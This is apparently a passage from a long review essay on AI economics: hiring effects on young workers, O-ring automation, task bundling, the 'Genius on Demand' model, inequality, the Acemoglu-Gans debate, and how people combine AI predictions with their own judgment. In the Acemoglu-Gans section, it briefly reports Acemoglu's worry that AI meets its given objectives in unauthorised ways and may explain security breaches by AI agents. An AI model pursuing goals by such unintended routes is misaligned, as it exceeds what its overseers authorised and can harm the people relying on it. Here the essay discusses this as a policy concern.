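Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they control for education, some of it appeared before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

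The timing also complicates the case that AI reduced hiring. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two papers in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in early 2022 but before ChatGPT appeared that November. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for factors such as interest rates, the decline among young workers became notable only in 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline in 2024, because the models were much better by then and more firms used them.

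Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25, using the US government's monthly household survey through August 2026. They compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers, because most of a year's graduates start looking for work in summer. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result.

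The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop widens the gap in the payroll study but isn't unemployed. Young people may be losing good jobs but still finding work, which is closer to Kotlikoff's worry than to the question in the book of whether there will still be jobs. Neither study measures how much pay such people lose.

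French data look similar. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 article for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Contract terminations have fallen too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. SIEPR reports that US unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among the least exposed.

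### Why automating part of a job can raise its value

Gans and Goldfarb have since offered a reason why experienced workers might not lose out. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026), a working paper for America's National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), applies the economist Michael Kremer's idea that in some work the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad part spoils the whole. The idea is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among these tasks, so when a machine takes over one of them, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better.

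Suppose, using invented numbers, that a worker has 30 hours a week for a job with three tasks, and the job's value is the product of their qualities. Ten hours on a task give it a quality of 0.5, and fifteen hours give it 0.75. Without a machine, the worker spends ten hours on each task, and the job is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend fifteen hours on each of the other two. Even if the machine's quality is only 0.3, lower than the worker's, the job is worth 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.17. If the machine matches the worker's 0.5, the job is worth 0.28, more than double its original value. Income from the job can rise too, because the tasks left to the worker now determine how good the result is.

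Automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the next, so firms may adopt several tools at once after years of apparent inaction. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), by other economists, also finds that automation happens in bursts, but attributes this to the order in which tasks are done. Both results are evidence against relying on the usual exposure scores, which measure the share of a job's tasks that AI could do. Gans and Goldfarb argue that these scores overstate job losses when tasks are complements.

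Automating part of a job can make it better for the workers who keep it without creating more jobs. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. A lawyer who no longer reviews documents can focus more on strategy, and lower prices may bring in more clients. Without more clients, fewer lawyers will do the remaining work. Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. When software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do may earn more.

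Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, adds that firms can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. This would fit the payroll data, in which experienced workers keep their jobs and firms hire fewer beginners, though those data can't show that it is the cause. It also complicates the optimistic reading of the O-ring paper, since one worker may gain focus while another loses a job.

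### When AI replaces routine workers altogether

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask what would happen if firms could hire unlimited numbers of AI "geniuses". In their model, routine workers extrapolate from what people already know, while geniuses, human or artificial, work out new answers at a cost that rises with the distance from existing knowledge.

The model places questions along a line of length 1, with one known answer in the middle. A routine worker's answer to a question at distance d from the known answer is worth 1 − d/D, where D is the distance at which extrapolating becomes useless. The authors assume that D is less than 0.5, so some questions are out of a routine worker's reach. A genius's answer is worth 1 − cd², where c measures how hard it is to produce new knowledge. This c is at least as high for AI geniuses as for human ones.

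In the short run, managers leave routine workers where they are. AI answers questions that nobody could answer before and some that human geniuses used to answer, and the geniuses move to the hardest ones. In the long run, managers reassign everything. If the AI's c is no more than 1/D², it then beats routine workers on every question they can answer. If D is 0.4, the limit is 6.25.

According to the paper's abstract, routine workers may lose all their work if AI "approaches" the efficiency of human geniuses. The model implies that they always lose it if AI matches that efficiency, or even falls somewhat short of it. This is because c is assumed to be at most 4 for human geniuses, while 1/D² is always above 4 because D is below 0.5. In this model, the slow reorganisation that *Power and Prediction* blames for AI's disappointing returns also protects these workers for a time.

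Much of this follows from the assumptions that the AI is in unlimited supply and works without human help, and that no new kinds of routine work appear. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have left out AI's most promising use, as a tool for workers. The economist Luis Garicano challenges the paper on the same grounds in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). The paper is a chapter of that book, which Agrawal edited with Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek.

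Garicano (2025) argues in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that workers who know less than the AI become redundant only if three conditions all hold. AI must be able to finish a job without a human, computing power must exceed what worthwhile problems can use, and turning people's vague needs into new problems that AI can solve must cost too much. If every job still requires a person to take responsibility, as in radiology, human time is the scarce input even when AI is free. Everybody then has work, but wage differences shrink because deep knowledge adds less when anyone can use a very capable machine.

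### Who gains from AI

Inequality could therefore rise or fall, which is consistent with the book's "perhaps". In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) propose that the direction depends on what makes good workers better than bad ones. If the difference is mainly in prediction, AI narrows the gap by giving everyone good predictions, but if it is mainly in judgment, AI widens the gap because good workers use the same predictions better.

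Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's example of AI narrowing the gap between workers is a study of call centres by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. An AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled staff by 34% but did little for the best staff, because it could predict what a skilled agent would say. Their example of AI widening the gap is a study by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a student at MIT, in which AI raised the output of the top tenth of scientists by 81% and hardly helped the weakest. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in that study's data or findings.

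The rule may still be right. SIEPR describes an experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI assistant. The less skilled ones ended up with lower revenues and profits than similar entrepreneurs without it, because they acted on generic advice that didn't suit their businesses. The more skilled ones picked out the suggestions that suited theirs. Choosing suggestions this way is judgment in the broad sense that Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb use in their articles for managers, and the experiment supports the rule much better than the study they cited.

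Agrawal and colleagues also apply the rule to countries. Call-centre work may move to lower-wage places such as India and raise pay there, while research becomes more concentrated in places that already have the best scientists. They want governments to teach complex decision-making, make it easier for talented people to move between countries, and help more regions build and adopt AI. These policies would do little for the routine workers described in *Genius on Demand*.

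### Who chooses what AI aims at

The 2025 article also takes superintelligence more seriously than the book, which joked about the end of the world. It opens with an imaginary island of millions of geniuses who work for modest wages, and warns that a few companies or nations might monopolise access to them. In October 2026 Gans returned to the question of control in a Twitter debate with Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the debate.

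Acemoglu had asked whose objectives AI should serve, since the people who run AI companies have different interests from American workers or people in poor countries. Gans agrees that this matters and restates a point from *Prediction Machines*, that with machine learning "there is always a human choosing the objective function", the measure of success that the system learns to maximise. People who rate a model's answers during training also put their judgment into it. Staff at AI companies therefore impose their choices on everyone else, and users may not notice the biases.

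Maximilian Kasy, an economist at Oxford, develops this point in *The Means of Prediction* (2025). He argues that the main conflict over AI is between the people who set its objectives and the people who live with the results, rather than between humans and machines. In his view, whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy sets the objectives, so he wants these resources under democratic control. Acemoglu likewise told Gans that democratic institutions should decide AI's direction. *Prediction Machines* treats the concentration of AI mainly as a competition problem, but breaking up a monopoly would not by itself give the public a say in what the remaining firms maximise.

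Acemoglu also fears that an AI may meet the objective its makers gave it in ways that nobody authorised, because nobody can specify a goal completely. He calls this "distorted intelligence" and suspects that it explains recent security breaches by AI agents. He expects such systems to fail more often as people demand more of them. Gans replies that an AI can be both distorted and superintelligent, which is what AI safety researchers have long worried about. Gans's claim that a human always chooses the objective doesn't remove this risk, because the human may choose one that doesn't capture what they want.

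Acemoglu and Gans disagree most about the remedy. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe domains and handle it more like a man-made pathogen than an everyday tool. Gans objects that such restrictions would have kept ordinary people from using AI, stopped start-ups and left experimentation to a few. He admits to a bias, as a co-founder of All Day TA, an AI start-up that he thinks cautious regulators would have banned. He would rather let people use AI and deal with problems as they appear. He is optimistic because societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions".

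The comparison with people is less reassuring than he suggests. Societies can manage people partly because one person can do only so much damage before others react, and because the threat of punishment deters many from trying. Learning from mistakes works for a bad recommendation or a faulty hiring tool, but it is a poor plan when the first serious mistake could be irreparable. Acemoglu's case for walls is stronger for those uses.

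## Whether machines can supply the judgment as well

When Gans tells Acemoglu that a human always chooses what an AI maximises, he is relying on a claim from *Prediction Machines*. The claim appears most plainly in *The Value of Judgment*, O'Reilly's extract from chapter 8: "Prediction machines don't provide judgment. Only humans do". Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb say this is because only people can express how much they prefer one result to another.

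Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb qualify this at the opening of the next chapter, chapter 9 (O'Reilly's *Predicting Judgment*). They describe how Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, had to teach its cars to stop smoothly because passengers dislike sudden braking. The cars therefore learned something about payoffs, because they learned how gently people like to stop.

### The objection that judgment is predictable

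Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb saw the difficulty before the book came out, and their working draft *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains how prediction could replace judgment. Suppose a doctor overrules a machine because she notices a hidden cost of the treatment it recommends. Her decision becomes data. After enough such decisions, the machine can infer when the cost arises and stop recommending the treatment in those cases. A hospital could speed this up by having the machine make more recommendations, so that doctors correct more of them.

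The draft lists three limits on machine judgment. Some events, such as presidential elections, are too rare to learn from. People may refuse to share the data. Workers who know they are training their replacement also have a reason to sabotage the training. The book similarly says that people keep some advantage as long as they can hide their feelings from machines. Kotlikoff found this hard to reconcile with the book's other claim that humans will always have to police the machines. None of the three limits rules out machine judgment in principle, and people also learn little from rare events. The draft acknowledges that human judgment is biased, so having less of it might improve many decisions.

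Peter McCluskey made a more general form of the objection in his 2019 review of *Prediction Machines* on his Bayesian Investor blog. He argued that an AI could eventually automate most judgment by predicting what a person would say after analysing the situation carefully. He thought this was many decades away, and expected the split between machine prediction and human judgment to work well in the near term.

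Goldfarb has credited the same objection to Andrea Prat, an economist at Columbia University who commented on the 2018 model. In the published version of the comment on *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), Prat argues nearly the opposite, that judgment is a problem "that cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". In Prat's example of university admissions, an AI trained on past students can predict an applicant's grades, but the university doesn't know how much good grades contribute to its ultimate goals, such as producing graduates who add to its reputation. Applicants also change their behaviour when a university changes its criteria, so it can't use data from the old system to learn what the new one would achieve. This is a better reason for doubt than a shortage of data, although a machine could in principle use the same theories of behaviour that Prat recommends to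 people.

Part of the dispute comes from the definition of judgment. In the 2016 draft, Agrawal and colleagues define it as an intervention that nobody can describe in advance, because a machine could take over anything describable. On that definition, whatever a machine learns to do stops being judgment, so the claim that only humans judge can never turn out false. The definition doesn't show how much judgment is left over, which is what matters for workers and firms.

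### Two kinds of judgment

By late 2024 AI could write, draw and program. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2024) argued in the Harvard Business Review article *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* that it still depended on data and human judgment, as in their earlier example of card fraud. But the article's passage on judgment is about deciding when and how to build and use AI, which is a narrower job than valuing the results of every decision.

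In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) divide judgment in two. Their model describes someone who uses a tool to improve a piece of work in rounds. Opportunity judgment is the ability to spot the next thing worth improving. Payoff judgment is the ability to turn a successful result into value, as when a doctor who has the right diagnosis also knows a treatment. The tool partly replaces skill at carrying out the work, which is separate from both kinds of judgment.

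Opportunity judgment always complements the tool. In the simplest version, a person spots another improvement with probability γ in each round and stops at the first failure, so the expected number of improvements is γ/(1 − γ). In an invented example, software raises the net value of each improvement to a designer from $100 to $150. A designer with a γ of 0.5 makes one improvement on average and gains $50 from the software, while a designer with a γ of 0.8 averages four and gains $200.

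Payoff judgment complements the tool only if people succeed more often with it. People put in less effort when they have a tool, and they may cut back so far that they succeed less often. An analyst who gets 80% of her forecasts right alone might get 75% right with a tool and still prefer to use it because it saves her time. But the better she is at acting on correct forecasts, the more she loses from the five-point drop. Agrawal and colleagues prove that accuracy always rises in their medical example, but they can't rule out a drop in general.

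The book's argument was about payoff judgment, but the unconditional result now applies to a different ability. The 2016 draft also split judgment into two kinds. In that draft, better prediction lowers the value of spotting hidden opportunities and raises the value of spotting hidden costs. Without a reliable scan, a doctor orders an invasive examination to be safe, and further thought matters only if it gives her a reason to skip it. Once a reliable scan shows nothing wrong, she skips the examination unless she thinks of a reason to go ahead. The draft's result and the 2025 paper's can both be true because they define "opportunity" differently. In the draft it is a hidden benefit of a risky choice, and in the paper it is a further piece of work to attempt.

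The 2025 model also implies that tools can first narrow wage differences and later widen them. A tool helps people with little skill most, but as it improves, differences in opportunity judgment matter more. This pattern requires people to differ enough in skill to begin with, and it requires judgment to remain with people. Agrawal and colleagues say in their introduction that generative AI supplies aspects of both kinds of judgment. But their model keeps each person's judgment the same when the tool is introduced, so it doesn't cover the case where software starts spotting opportunities.

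### Goldfarb's position in 2026

Goldfarb said in a 2026 interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book discusses machine translation, but its main examples of disruption include driving and radiology. Self-driving took longer than he expected.

Goldfarb also thinks that he and his co-authors stressed the wrong parts of the book. He summarizes its three ideas as cheaper prediction, the unanticipated uses people would find for it, and its complements. For several years they concentrated on the first and third, and told firms to look for prediction problems. He now suspects that the second was the most important. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract isn't looking for a prediction problem, even though the software still uses statistics. This weakens the case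 for starting with the AI canvas, whose first box is for what the firm needs to know.

Goldfarb accepts that a machine with enough data can learn to predict judgment, and that people then "move up the stack" to harder decisions. But he says that there may never be enough data, that people's tastes change, and that the machine needs a model of cause and effect because nobody observes what would have happened after a different choice. Andrey Fradkin, one of the hosts, pointed out that humans can't observe this either. Goldfarb agreed, and said he suspects that language models already build something like a model of the world from text.

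The other host, Seth Benzell, tested the distinction between prediction and judgment with the umbrella protests in Hong Kong. A system that has learned to associate umbrellas with rain would misread a crowd of protesters, and perhaps a human would not. Goldfarb called this a failure of prediction. If the system then leaves a sprinkler off because it expects rain, and the plants die, judgment is deciding whether the loss justifies paying for a better forecast. Fradkin answered that a model might already make that decision. Goldfarb replied that somebody still has to decide how to act when a model is right 99.99% of the time instead of 99.9999%. Over a million decisions, that is the difference between 100 mistakes and one, and how much it matters depends on the consequences of a mistake.

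This argument gives good reason to think that payoffs still matter when predictions are nearly perfect, but less reason to think that people will have much judging to do. Once a gardener has told the system how bad it would be to lose a plant, they don't have to tell it again.

Goldfarb's most practical point is that a firm buying AI hands over part of its judgment to the vendor, which has already decided what the model should treat as important. He advises managers to decide what outcomes they want before they meet a seller, who will otherwise persuade them to want whatever the product delivers. Like Gans, he notes that this can give power to the few companies that build the leading models.

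### Has judgment itself become cheap?

In *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, Lauri Lovén (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Oulu in Finland, argues that judgment, which the book treats as scarce, has become abundant. Lovén counts selecting, ranking, attributing and certifying as judgment. An AI that ranks job applications or writes a peer review produces a competent-looking judgment at almost no cost, rather than a raw prediction for a person to judge.

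According to Lovén, four other things become scarce:

- claims that somebody has actually verified
- the legitimacy that makes people accept a decision
- a reliable record of who or what produced it
- a community's tolerance for delegating its thinking to machines

Institutions used to assume that work that looked competent usually came from competent people. That assumption no longer holds because AI reduces the effort of producing plausible work faster than the effort of checking it. Academic journals, for example, can receive more AI-assisted papers than their reviewers can read.

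Lovén's essay is an opinion piece and presents no data. The qualifier "competent-looking" also matters, because if nobody has checked the rankings and reviews, verdicts have become abundant but good judgment may be as scarce as before. Richard Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, therefore calls such verdicts machine evaluation and separates them from deciding which criteria matter and from authorising an action. Jev is a model sold for making quick, structured decisions inside other software. Hill hypothesises that a firm that used to check a tenth of its transactions might use cheap evaluation to check them all.

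Lovén and the authors of *Prediction Machines* are partly talking about different activities, and the evidence on these activities points in different directions.

### Knowing what people want

Kevin Bryan takes a middle position and calls judgment "a sliding scale". In his Justified Posteriors interview, he imagines an AI that watches a person's face in light and heavy rain and learns how much that person dislikes getting wet. At that point, the AI has taken over the judgment about whether to carry an umbrella. Bryan says Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb understood this when he discussed it with them in 2016 and 2017.

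He nevertheless thinks judgment still limits what AI can do, because no major language model changes how it operates for each user. Models store a few facts about each user and look them up. This may be less of an obstacle than he suggests, since a model that reads a note saying someone hates umbrellas doesn't need retraining to act on it. Preferences that nobody has written down are harder for a model to act on. Goldfarb describes an AI manager at a large healthcare organisation who hears more than 20 sales pitches a week and picks one or two. The manager knows which decisions his colleagues insist on controlling, who has the power to resist a change, and who would put up with it but be miserable. When Benzell suggested an AI could do this job, Goldfarb said it might in principle, but that this was a long way off.

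In the experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, the less skilled did worse by following generic advice, which fits Goldfarb's view. But they may have done worse only because the assistant had too little information about each business. Neither the experiment nor the manager's story measures how well current models predict an individual's preferences when given plenty of information.

### Choosing what to work on

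Agrawal and colleagues found very little research that separates skill from the two kinds of judgment. The exception they cite is a 2024 study by Roldán-Monés, who gave an AI tool to randomly chosen participants in a university debating competition. The tool helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer and helped stronger ones with credibility, rhetoric and refuting opponents. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as skill and the rest as judgment. This reading is generous, because rhetoric is largely execution and the study was not designed to separate skill from judgment.

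Jason Furman (2026) gives a more detailed account in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, and believes about ten people with AI could now do most of the work of its staff of about 35. As a junior staff member under President Clinton, he tracked economic data, wrote memos, drafted reports and helped with speeches. He thinks AI could do 95% of that job. The other 5% was looking after his boss, Joseph Stiglitz, on trips, which included finding him a new tie after a spill.

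Furman's 95% estimate assumes that Stiglitz, Janet Yellen and other senior people would still direct the work. He would also want his remaining staff to talk constantly with other economists, to find new ideas and have their own challenged. These are one man's estimates, and many former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version. But he has both done this work and directed it, and most of what he would hand over is analysis and writing on questions someone else has chosen.

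Furman has built a system called Paperwright that needs only a brief instruction to produce an economics paper within ten hours. He thinks AI threatens mathematicians more than people in many other disciplines, but mathematics has a similar division of labour. AI has been solving problems that Paul Erdős had picked out as worth solving and left open. An AI can propose problems too, but it may take years to find out whether they were good ones.

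### Checking results

People who check a machine's output need to know when to trust it. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists AI predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance. The radiologists often overrode confident predictions and often gave up their own better assessments for uncertain ones, and the tool did little to help them tell the two cases apart.

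An example with invented numbers shows how a good tool can produce this result. Suppose an AI is confident in half of all cases and is right in 95% of those, but in only 60% of the rest. A radiologist working alone is right 80% of the time in both groups. A radiologist who follows the AI only when it is confident is right 87.5% of the time. One who follows it only when it is not confident is right 70% of the time, which is worse than working alone. A group that includes both kinds of radiologist could easily gain nothing on average.

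*Prediction Machines* treats the person as someone who adds judgment to a machine's forecast. But the radiologists first had to combine that forecast with their own, and they did it badly. When people combine forecasts badly, a hospital may do better to let either the AI or the radiologist decide each case alone.

Experiments of this kind can mislead, however. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding whether to detain people before trial saw a computer's risk score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who gets scores for only half the cases may ignore them all to treat defendants consistently. In one of Raji and Liu's models, the judge follows the scores only after seeing them in more than a certain share of cases. If that share were 60%, an experiment that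 supplied scores in half the cases would find no effect, even though supplying them in every case would change decisions. Raji and Liu also model judges who lose trust after seeing errors, or who stop responding when the tool labels too many defendants high-risk. A result from one experiment may therefore not carry over to a different tool or a full rollout.

Firms could use AI to check AI instead, but several machine checkers may be little more reliable than one. Hill cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, provided about as much information as two independent votes. If independent judges were each right 80% of the time, a majority of nine would be right about 98% of the time, but two who tossed a coin whenever they disagreed would be right 80% of the time, the same as one judge. Kohli's result supports Lovén's claim that verification stays scarce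 when verdicts become easy to produce, at least on the tasks in that study.

### Having the authority to decide

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *From prediction to transformation*, expected the right to make decisions to move to wherever judgment is still needed. Furman's account suggests that authority also keeps some people in work, apart from any need for their judgment. He says AI could not have replaced him as chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, because he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the President, testifying to Congress and making speeches. He also says junior staff at the National Economic Council, a White House office that hires similar young economists, are probably safer from replacement than even some senior staff at the Council of Economic Advisers, because they run meetings and build coalitions to get policies adopted.

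Furman describes these as jobs AI can't do, but that is only part of the reason people still do them. An AI could probably answer many of a senator's questions about the economy, but Congress wants an official to answer them because it can hold an official responsible. A doctor must sign off a scan for the same reason. Rules like these can remain in place even after machines can do the work as well as people. Lovén warns that a licensed professional may go on charging for scarce judgment after a machine has taken over most of the work.

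Formal authority also doesn't guarantee that a person actually makes the decisions. In their 2016 draft, Agrawal and colleagues consider a person responsible for more decisions than they can attend to. This person does best to think hard about the cases where judgment matters most and follow the machine in the rest, including some where their own judgment would have improved the result. If the cases where judgment matters most become more common, the person concentrates on fewer kinds of decision and leaves more to the machine. Hill adds that organisations shift decisions to software in the same way when they set a threshold above which it acts without human approval. If a hospital's doctors look closely only at the scans that the software marks as doubtful, the software is deciding the others, even if a doctor signs the reports.
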